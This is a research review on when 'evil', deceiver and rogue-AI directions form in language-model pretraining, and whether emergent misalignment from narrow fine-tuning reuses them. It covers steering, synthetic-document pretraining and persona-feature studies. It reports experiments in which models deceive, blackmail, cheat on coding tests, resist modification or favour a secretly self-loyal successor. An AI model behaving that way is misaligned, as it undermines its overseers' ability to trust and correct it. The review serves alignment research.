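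Noise in the vectors may also explain the late date. She and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activation differences varies most. Early in pretraining, this direction explained hardly more of the variation than the next few did, so the vector was probably close to arbitrary. They report that simple differences of means can give similar alignment scores, which makes it less likely that their method alone caused the delay.

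They also fine-tuned every checkpoint lightly on dialogues before steering it. The only very early date, for *evil* in Olmo 3, therefore comes from steering raw text predictors, while the later dates come from models with at least some chat training. Three comparisons that differ in so many other ways can't establish a rule, but steering the Crystal checkpoints without fine-tuning would test it directly. That might be difficult, because She and colleagues found that the base model gave no meaningful answers in their tests.

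### Why detection and steering can come apart

A difference between activations is enough to detect a concept, but steering works only if later layers use that difference. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first identified the directions at each layer along which interventions most affect later computation, then trained linear classifiers restricted to a space of 128 such directions. These detected concepts nearly as well as ordinary classifiers and steered substantially better. The ordinary classifiers had evidently relied in part on differences that hardly affect what the model writes.

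An early checkpoint could have many differences of this kind. Word counts already separate crimes from everyday tasks at step 0, before the later layers have learned to use them. Restricting the harmfulness classifiers in the same way at each checkpoint would test whether steering with them starts to work late because the direction was poorly chosen or because the network can't yet use any direction for harm.

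*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds another possibility and brings in some evidence from Pythia. A model may hold information about a concept in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read. The difference of two averages then points in a direction that has little effect on the output. To estimate that effect, the study passes the steering vector through the model's last step, which converts activations into next-token scores. If $C$ stands for this step, then approximately

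$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so the effect of adding $d$ depends on which tokens $C(d)$ makes more likely. The study scores how well this final step can read each concept from the activations. Across concepts, the best score at any layer had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the efficiency of steering in Pythia-2.8B and two other models.

The Pythia result concerns the finished model, so it gives no onset date. But Pythia has closely spaced early checkpoints, and the score doesn't require fluent writing, so researchers could test whether a concept becomes readable to a nonlinear classifier before it becomes readable to the model's own final step. Villainy would be difficult to test this way because a malicious answer can begin with almost any word, whereas a concept tied to a few words shows up clearly in next-token scores.

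### *Evil* in descriptions, dialogues and stories

Even at one checkpoint, there is more than one *evil* vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an *evil* vector from the final Olmo 3 base model in each of three formats. The first describes Alex's character and asks what he would do, the second gives example dialogues and stops before Alex's next line, and the third gives example stories and asks for a new one. The table shows how much each vector raised the *evil* score in each format.

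| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

In their check with two different judges, the cosine similarities between vectors from different formats were 0.43 to 0.48. Yet a vector from another format had 64 to 136 per cent of the effect of the tested format's own vector, with an average of 96. It should have had less than half the effect if steering worked only through the part of a push that lies along the tested format's own vector. On dialogues, the vector from dialogues was the least effective of the three. The measured effects are noisy, so this ranking may not be reliable, but the vectors' effects are clearly much more similar than their directions.

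The format matters more in Apertus. The cosines there are also below 0.5, but each format responded most to its own vector. Vectors from other formats had 25 to 89 per cent of that vector's effect, with an average of 62 per cent.

Some of the difference in angle could be sampling noise. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely even when all prompts are of one type. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated extractions had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. In Olmo 3, only 14 per cent of the dialogue pairs passed the filter. That would leave about 14 pairs if the researchers started with 100, as they did for descriptions.

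The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let $r_a$ be the cosine one would expect between two independent extractions in format $a$, and $r_b$ the same for format $b$. If the noise in the two formats is unrelated, then

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

The measured cosine between the description and dialogue vectors is 0.47. If $r$ is 0.9 for descriptions, the true directions could be identical only if $r$ for dialogues were about 0.25. A vector that noisy would be unlikely to steer as well as the dialogue vector does, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the low cosine. Extracting the vector several times from fresh dialogues would show whether it does.

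The three vectors also produce somewhat different kinds of villain. In Olmo 3, harm as a means to an end is the most common kind of harm with all three. The description vector produces more attacks on people who have challenged the character, while the dialogue vector produces more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. In Apertus, however, the dialogue vector produces noticeably more sadism, so the differences between formats are not consistent across models. The description vector also damages the text more, with an average coherence of 56 out of 100, compared with about 71 for each of the others.

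Whether these count as the same direction depends on the use. Someone steering a model can treat them as versions of one direction, at least in Olmo 3. Monitoring activations for signs of malice requires more care, because a detector's output depends directly on the angle of the direction it uses. A detector built from descriptions might miss a villain in a dialogue, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test detection across formats.

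The first *evil* vector is roughly 73 degrees from the final one. At the final checkpoint, switching from descriptions to dialogues turns the vector by about 62 degrees. Changing the prompt format therefore moves the vector almost as far as nearly all of pretraining does, so a low cosine with the final vector can't show that an early direction was a different one.

Mutual steering is a better criterion, provided that vectors for related traits such as *impolite* do worse on the same test. By that standard, the three formats in Olmo 3 probably share a direction for *evil* or for hostility more generally. We can't yet conclude that the *evil* vectors from step 3,000 and the finished assistant share a direction, because the early vector has almost no effect on the assistant, and the reverse test, adding the assistant's vector to the early checkpoint, is missing.

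## Whether villain, deceiver and rogue-AI directions have each been dated

Moskvoretskii and colleagues dated the villain direction by following a direction for *evil* through the pretraining of two open models. No published study appears to have done the same for a character who deceives or for a rogue AI that turns against its developers. Some experiments come closer to the rogue-AI case by changing what models learn about AI during training, but they mostly measure the models' behavior rather than their internal directions.

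### The villain

The villain direction has been dated for a character called Alex, whose *evil* direction appears within the first 1 per cent of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. That date may not apply to villains who aren't human, because the test situations involve human concerns such as lost wallets and business rivals. The vector could represent malice in any character or only in people.

The definition of *evil* also combines harm with manipulation. A model might learn to represent a brutal villain well before a cunning one, and the combined trait would hide this difference in timing. Researchers could separate the two by describing one version of Alex who hurts people but never lies and another who lies constantly but never hurts anyone.

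### The deceiver

Maruyama and Pace followed a truthfulness direction through pretraining, but their result doesn't show when a deceiver direction appears, because whether a statement is true doesn't determine whether the speaker is being deceptive. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia says something false without deceiving anyone when they repeat it in good faith. A man who has broken a vase can deceive people about who broke it by saying, truthfully, that the cat was in the room this morning.

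A little algebra shows how this could lead to a wrong date. Suppose the activation on a text is roughly

$$h = a + t\,u + d\,w$$

where $t$ is 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true, and $d$ is 1 if the speaker means to mislead and 0 otherwise. The vector $u$ is the direction for falsehood, $w$ is the direction for deceit, and $a$ covers everything else. Subtracting the average for honest speakers from the average for deceivers gives

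$$\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} = w + (p^{+} - p^{-})\,u$$

where $p^{+}$ is the share of the deceivers' statements that are false and $p^{-}$ is the share for honest speakers. If these are 90 and 10 per cent, the result is $w + 0.8u$. At a checkpoint where the model represents falsehood but not deceit, this vector would still separate the two sets of texts, and a researcher would date the deceiver too early. The falsehood term cancels only if both kinds of speaker make false statements equally often. The texts would therefore need to include honest mistakes and misleading truths.

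The method used for *evil* could be adapted to deception by describing an Alex who deceives people and an Alex who is scrupulously honest. Each situation would have to state what Alex knows, because otherwise the judge couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. An early checkpoint might write fluent continuations that are inconsistent with what Alex knows, and few of those would pass the filter. The fluency limit would then probably delay the measured onset more than it does for *evil*.

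Of the traits that have been dated, *sycophantic* is the closest to deceptive, since flatterers often say things they don't believe. But its definition only requires agreeing with people whether or not they are right, which a character could do sincerely.

### The rogue AI

A direction for a rogue AI could have a different date from *evil* because it depends on more than a representation of malice. The model needs at least:

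- a concept of an AI system as something that can speak and act
- training text in which such systems lie, seize power or resist being shut down
- a link between those systems and the character the model writes as when it answers a user

The concept of a rogue AI, and text about it, may be available early in training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, searched a web corpus for text about AI and for text that mentions robots or other intelligent machines alongside words such as "dangerous" or "manipulates". They flagged 9.3 per cent of the corpus, but they preferred false alarms to misses, so the true share is smaller. The *evil* direction first worked in Olmo 3 after 12.6 billion tokens of training. Even if only a tenth of the flagged text were about AI, that many tokens of such a corpus would include about 120 million on the subject, or roughly 900 novels'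 worth.

The link to the model's own role could come much later. Lu and colleagues think that the assistant's association with being an AI comes from post-training, although their test favoured human speakers. A finished model can also predict what a rogue AI would do without behaving like one. Tice and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 several thousand questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent when they asked what a misaligned AI would choose.

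A rogue-AI direction could therefore have several onset dates. It might first separate texts about rogue AIs from texts about well-behaved ones, become able to steer a story about an AI much later, and affect how an assistant answers in its own voice much later still.

It is also possible that there is no separate rogue-AI direction, and that the model simply combines *evil* with its concept of an AI. To test this, researchers could write matched texts about malicious and kind humans and malicious and kind AIs, and compute

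$$v = (\bar h_{\text{AI, malicious}} - \bar h_{\text{AI, kind}}) - (\bar h_{\text{human, malicious}} - \bar h_{\text{human, kind}})$$

If $v$ is no larger than expected by chance, malice looks the same in both kinds of character at that checkpoint. The rogue AI would then not need a separate date, because it would be available as soon as the model had both *evil* and the concept of an AI. If $v$ is large and steers the model towards typical rogue-AI behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, $v$ is worth dating separately.

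### Training models on different text about AI

Checkpoints can show when a direction forms but not which text produced it. Developers usually shuffle the pretraining corpus, so novels, crime reports and essays about AI all appear throughout training at a fairly steady rate. By the time a direction forms, the model has trained on all three kinds of text. To find the cause, researchers have to train models on different text and compare the results.

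Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. There were four conditions:

- *Unfiltered* used the ordinary corpus.
- *Filtered* replaced the flagged text about AI with other text from the same corpus.
- *Misalignment upsampled* added synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly, amounting to about 1 per cent of the tokens.
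- *Alignment upsampled* added the same amount of text in which AIs face similar temptations and behave well.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on the Olmo 3 recipe. For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions from published texts on AI safety. In one question, the model is in charge of designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from a textbook. The table shows what percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned answer when the prompt described it as an AI.

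| Condition | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After SFT and DPO, article questions | After SFT and DPO, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Misalignment upsampled | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Alignment upsampled | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |

The benefit of the aligned documents is the clearest result. The base model's misaligned answers fell from 44.7 to 9.2 per cent on the article questions, partly because the training data contained about 2,800 documents for each of those questions. The fall from 39.6 to 5.9 per cent on the textbook questions is better evidence of a general change. Most of the benefit remained after post-training.

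The evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model worse is mixed. Removing most text about AI reduced misaligned answers on both sets of questions. Adding more stories about bad AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on the article questions but had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained with these added stories gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning more about bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

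If their explanation is right, the base model trained on extra stories about bad AIs should have a clearer rogue-AI direction than the unfiltered model, even though its assistant behaves better by default. In that case, the strength of a direction in the base model would be a poor guide to how the assistant will behave.

The prompts also give a hint about the model's own role. Without a system prompt, the post-trained unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer on 34.9 per cent of the article questions and 29.2 per cent of the textbook questions. Telling it "You are an AI assistant" raised these figures to 41.0 and 38.8 per cent, but raised the filtered model's figures by only about one point. This difference is consistent with ordinary web text having taught the unfiltered model to associate AI with bad behaviour. But the same sentence made Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B give fewer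 misaligned answers, even though they had also trained on unfiltered text about AI. Their post-training may have given the word "AI" better associations.

Each condition is a single training run that took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The published errors cover variation between prompt wordings but not between runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

All four models became broadly misaligned, whether Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. No condition was consistently better than the others. After training on the financial advice, even the model with the aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when someone asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The filtered model had trained on very little text about rogue AIs, so emergent misalignment doesn't seem to need much of it.

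### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only near the end of base training, either during mid-training or during an extra billion tokens afterwards. Both groups received about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion in the original versions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the article questions, again with the model described as an AI. Without synthetic documents, the figures were 44.7% for the base model and 41.0% after post-training.

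| When the model received the documents | Bad AIs, base model | Bad AIs, after post-training | Good AIs, base model | Good AIs, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Mid-training only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 6.0 | 20.2 |
| After mid-training | 73.5 | 47.5 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The late documents had a much larger effect on the base models, although there were fewer of them. Late stories about bad AIs also left the assistant slightly worse than the unfiltered one, whereas such stories throughout training left it better. When a rogue-AI direction forms may therefore be a poor predictor of the model's default behaviour, because a small amount of text in the last 1 per cent of base training can change that behaviour substantially.

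During the first 2,000 steps of mid-training (about 8.4 billion tokens), the model that trained on stories about bad AIs throughout began giving considerably fewer misaligned answers, although the share of such stories in its training text stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. All the models began training on multiple-choice questions in mid-training, so their earlier answers may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

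The late effect seems narrower than these figures suggest. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues used the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another on 340 million tokens about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training.

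On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment and largely disappeared in tests that resembled the documents less. One of these tests used real ChatGPT conversations that had tended to elicit deception, and a second model checked the reasoning for deception. The models trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs scored about the same. They differed clearly on only two of the seven chat tests. The model trained on good AIs was less willing to blackmail someone, while the model trained on bad AIs did better on difficult questions about human wellbeing. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

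Both sets of documents improved the chat results over the model that received neither. OpenAI suggests that any exposure to text about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well. Reinforcement learning affected the chat and agent test results more than the documents did.

This is good evidence against assuming that a short stage of training on stories about AI will change behaviour broadly. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because all three copies came from the same pretrained model, which had already trained on whatever its web text contained about AI. OpenAI suggests that changes made earlier in training might last better.

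### Differences that appear only after post-training

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested such an earlier change in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted comments into about a tenth of the documents. Each comment gives a character's view of the document. The character has a fixed set of values, which the researchers wrote down in a constitution of 35 articles. A special marker for the assistant comes before every comment. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 per cent of the training text.

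They then trained the model on 300,000 example conversations in which the assistant answers as this character. They call this step *persona binding* because it attaches the character from pretraining to the assistant. A standard model trained without the comments went through the same SFT.

To compare the two, Minder and colleagues used dilemmas in which an AI can choose a risky action. In one example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. At the end of pretraining, the model with the comments chose the risky action only 2.8 percentage points less often than the standard model. After SFT, the gap was 18.2 points. On a test of whether the models followed the constitution, the gap grew from a statistically insignificant 2.8 points to 11.5.

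Anyone who tested only the base models would have concluded that the comments made little difference. The effects of pretraining can therefore be missing from a base model's behaviour, and a character may have formed even if behaviour stays the same across checkpoints.

The hidden difference has two possible explanations. The base model may already have contained the character without it affecting the answers, because the dilemmas were plain text and the character had appeared in pretraining only after the special marker. Or pretraining may have made the character easier to learn during SFT without fully forming it. We would expect a usable direction for the character at the base checkpoints only if the first explanation is right.

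Another experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with the comments still cited the missing article, at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, while the standard model never did. The model with the comments must have retained something from pretraining, though citing an article's number is closer to factual knowledge than to a value.

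The sizes of the two gaps aren't perfectly comparable, since the base models received plain text and the assistants received chat prompts. The content of the SFT examples also matters, because the model's particular advantage on the risky dilemmas did not appear when the researchers paired the same user prompts with ordinary answers. A model can therefore look unchanged after SFT if the examples don't match the character it learned earlier.

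Developers could look for hidden differences by applying the same short SFT to many pretraining checkpoints. This would take little compute, since the default SFT set contains about 145 million tokens, or 0.03 per cent of the pretraining text. It would show when pretraining had made a character available to the assistant, but the SFT examples themselves could create some of the effect. The effect might not appear at all in small models. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the comments reduced risky choices by only 2.2 points after SFT.

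Minder and colleagues also tried adding the comments only at the end of pretraining. This made the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests but didn't reduce its risky choices. Tice and colleagues found strong late effects, but the late documents that changed behaviour in their experiment described situations very similar to the test questions, whereas the constitution and the comments never targeted the dilemmas. Together with OpenAI's results, this suggests that late text mainly changes answers to similar questions. Confirming this would take an experiment that uses the same documents and the same tests at each stage.

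The dilemmas also suggest that the rogue AI may not be a single character. Training with the comments from the start reduced deception and power-seeking the most, but the standard model made the fewest risky choices on dilemmas about resisting human attempts to modify the AI. Deceiving people and refusing correction are both familiar rogue-AI behaviours, yet the same training text reduced the first and increased the second. A study that looks for one rogue-AI direction might therefore average over several.

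None of these experiments measured a direction for a villain, a deceiver or a rogue AI. Tice and colleagues released their models partly so that others could probe and steer them, and OpenAI report only behaviour. Minder and colleagues removed a refusal direction from their finished models. The models trained with the comments from the start then became much easier to trick into harmful answers but still made fewer risky choices than the other models, so the difference in choices depends on more than refusal.

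Minder and colleagues have released their pretraining checkpoints, so other researchers could extract directions for deceptive and honest AIs at the same step of the standard run and the run with comments. If the directions differed between the runs before SFT, that would show that the comments had changed how the model represents such characters while its answers to the dilemmas were still almost the same.

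## Whether emergent misalignment uses the directions formed in pretraining

An *evil* direction that forms early in pretraining explains emergent misalignment only if narrow fine-tuning moves the model along that direction. The dating studies don't test whether it does. They show how a model behaves when a researcher pushes its activations towards *evil*, but training on insecure code or bad medical advice might change the model in some other way. Finding the direction in a base model doesn't show that it causes misalignment, since the base model presumably also has directions for unrelated things such as French and legal prose.

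*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the *inference* account, which is close to the persona selection model, bad examples are evidence about their author, and fine-tuning shifts an existing representation of that author, which affects answers on every subject at once. On the *accumulation* account, fine-tuning changes many weights to fit the narrow task, and some of these changes happen to affect unrelated answers.

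Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. The bad behaviour would then still come from pretraining, but it wouldn't require a particular villain direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing accounts are based on different models, data and training setups, so the existing results can't show which is correct.

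### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI chat model, before and after narrow fine-tuning. Their sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Zahraei and colleagues used on Tülu 3, rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

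$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is one direction in the dictionary, $a_i$ is its strength in this activation, and $b$ is a constant. The dictionary had 2.1 million directions, but only 64 could be active for any one token, so each direction, called a latent or feature, tends to stand for something fairly specific. Researchers work out what a direction stands for by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

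The autoencoder learned its features from the GPT-4o *base* model's middle-layer activations on pretraining documents. Wang and colleagues then applied it to the finished GPT-4o and to copies fine-tuned on insecure code or on wrong advice about one subject, such as health or car maintenance. They measured which features were more active after fine-tuning on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers. They then steered GPT-4o with 1,000 of these features and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

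They call the most effective feature the *toxic persona*. In web text, it is strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two wartime airmen joking about firing at mansions. In chat logs, it is strong in jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training), especially those telling the model to play a character. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

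The feature's activity also increased substantially when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Some version of this direction must have existed before post-training, because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the base model's activations, and its training would not have favored a direction that never helped to reconstruct them. But this doesn't show when in base training the direction formed, and Wang and colleagues only hypothesize that personas form in pretraining.

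The comparison was also limited to directions already in the autoencoder's dictionary. If fine-tuning had created a completely new direction, the autoencoder would have missed it or spread it over existing entries. Steering shows that the toxic persona can cause misalignment, but not how much of the change from fine-tuning it accounts for.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and the mix of features depends on the training data. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than copies trained on subtly wrong advice, and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. Copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention control or violations of privacy. An *evil* vector extracted from text about Alex may correspond to only part of this mix.

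Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed safety-related questions and refusals from this model's post-training data, then rewarded it for answering every request. Before the narrow fine-tuning, the model scored 7 per cent for misalignment, mostly because of bad answers in a few areas. Fine-tuning on wrong advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version after the same training. This is hard to explain if emergent misalignment is simply the erosion of safety training, because the helpful-only model had little safety training to lose. But it was still a post-trained assistant, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would behave the same way.

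Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature for harmful jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, they searched a million web documents from an open corpus instead for text that activates such features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

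Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. So training on text that activates a villain feature doesn't necessarily push an assistant towards villainy. The inference account could explain this, because a story about a villain is evidence about a character in the story, while a malicious answer to a user is evidence about the assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the response format or the phrasing of model-written text could be responsible.

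### Removing a persona subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf tested more directly whether fine-tuning needs a structure that already exists. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, write answers under a neutral system prompt, then ran each answer through the model twice more. One run's system prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other's described the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical in both runs, so any difference in the model's activations on it came from the description of the speaker.

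Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each domain. Together, the four directions define that domain's persona *subspace*. The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 across the domains, on a scale where 1 means identical, while random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. Random subspaces are a weak comparison, though, and subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across the domains, at 0.801. A more informative result is that 82 per cent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

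Nadaf fixed the persona subspace before any misaligned fine-tuning, then removed it from the activations at every step of training on bad advice. Du and colleagues similarly removed a single refusal direction.

In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

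| Intervention | With the persona subspace | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without intervention | 27.7 | – |
| Removal throughout fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Addition to the original model, highest usable strength | 45.4 | 0 |

As the strength of the addition increased, the rate rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 per cent. Together with the removal result, this is the strongest evidence so far that narrow fine-tuning uses something already in the model.

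The timing of the removal made a large difference. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and removed the subspace only while the finished model answered, misalignment fell by about a third. Either fine-tuning had created other ways to produce the same behaviour, or the later removal was a weaker intervention. Removing the subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect. A test of whether fine-tuning uses an early direction should therefore examine the activations, since the weight changes can look unrelated to that direction.

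Nadaf acknowledges that the study covers only one model and one method of fine-tuning. That model had already been through post-training, so the subspace could have formed in pretraining, in post-training or partly in each. The subspace also overlaps with the model's Assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565. Removing only the part at right angles to that direction still prevented misalignment, so the overlap alone doesn't explain the effect, but this result doesn't show when the subspace formed.

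The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Perhaps being a reckless medical adviser is itself part of the persona. Or the removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, in which case the result is much less specific. Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment, so anything that made all the answers look safer would have lowered both. Asking the protected model to write a villain's dialogue would be a useful test.

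The random control is also limited. It had the same number of directions as the persona subspace, but it was not matched for how much of the model's ordinary activity those directions carry. Removing a subspace that carries more of this activity could interfere more with learning.

### How far fine-tuning moves along the direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured how average activations in Qwen2.5-32B changed after training on insecure code. They compared this change with a persona direction taken from the difference between misaligned and aligned responses.

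The outcome depended on the training method. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, gave a misalignment rate of 3.4 per cent at low ranks (very small matrices), compared with 0.3 per cent for full fine-tuning on the same data. The activations moved slightly towards the persona under LoRA with the smallest matrices (cosine 0.17) and slightly away from it under full fine-tuning (cosine −0.10).

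These signs fit the inference account, but the overlap is small. A cosine of 0.17 means only about 3 per cent of the squared length of the change lies along the persona direction. The rest presumably includes learning to write this kind of code. The small component along the persona direction could still cause most of the misbehaviour, so finding out whether it does requires blocking the shift as well as measuring it.

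Blocking can also increase misalignment, which rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice. The increase held across three training seeds. Nadaf's method sets the component along the subspace to zero, whereas steering away can make it negative, and training may then compensate. The two studies also used different training methods, so the contrast may have other causes.

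### Evidence that reaches back to the base model

Another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt is more informative about the direction's origin. They took the persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This produced misaligned answers 2.83 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. The effect is small, but shared pretraining is the natural explanation for it, because the models' separate post-training can't have given them common coordinates for the direction.

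Fine-tuning a base model directly excludes the effects of post-training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a study of 12 open models. They used 240 unfinished sentences, which base models can complete as easily as assistants can. One, for example, was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, for two random seeds.

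| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, assistant | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Each base model became significantly misaligned with only one seed, and Schreiber and Goldstein classify both results as partial. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base result is significant only at p < 0.05, and one such result could easily occur by chance among two dozen comparisons. The Qwen3-30B-Base result is statistically stronger (p < 0.001) but amounts to only one point out of 10. So emergent misalignment may not need post-training, though this isn't firmly established.

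Post-training seems to make the effect stronger in DeepSeek. With the second seed, the base model showed no significant misalignment until after step 36 of about 40, while the assistant showed it after step 8. Across all the models, those that started better aligned lost more alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein think this fits erosion and cite the finding in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that misaligned and base-model activations lie close together along a shared alignment direction. But they caution that well-aligned models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

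Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether the base model's activations could predict later misalignment. They recorded its activations on test prompts alone, without answers, and projected them onto 150 random directions. A simple statistical model using the squared projections predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation across prompts in how aligned the assistant's answers were after narrow fine-tuning. The assistant's activations before that fine-tuning predicted this variation about as well.

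The base model therefore represents something about a prompt that is related to how the misaligned assistant will answer it, but this need not be a persona. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that prompts differ in how much room they leave for a coherent harmful answer. For example, a question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize a mathematics passage. A base model could easily represent this difference, which would help predict the scores even if no villain direction were involved. A better test of the persona account would be to project the same activations onto *evil* vectors from pretraining and compare the predictions with those from random directions.

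### Doubts about the phenomenon

An explanation of emergent misalignment also has to account for the cases where it doesn't appear. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, models that became misaligned had already learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task by their last checkpoint without misalignment. This delay is a problem for the simplest version of the inference account, in which every bad example should make a malicious author more likely from the start. However, a gradual change might stay invisible until it passes some threshold, as the early rise of the toxic persona in GPT-4o suggests.

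The type of training data explains some of the disagreement about model size. Vetter and colleagues misaligned all four of their models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Misalignment rates ranged from 17 to 35 per cent. Small models can evidently become broadly misaligned, though training them on insecure code is a poor way to produce this effect.

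Nadaf's own training runs also failed to reproduce an important control result. In the original discovery, training on insecure code caused broad misalignment, but training on the same code presented as teaching material largely didn't. This is a main reason for thinking that the apparent intention behind the code matters. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the teaching version led to misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the ordinary version. The ordinary version produced more misalignment only in the first training step, and the difference was small.

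*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea of a single misaligned persona direction. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on different data and extracted misalignment directions from them. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost orthogonal, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

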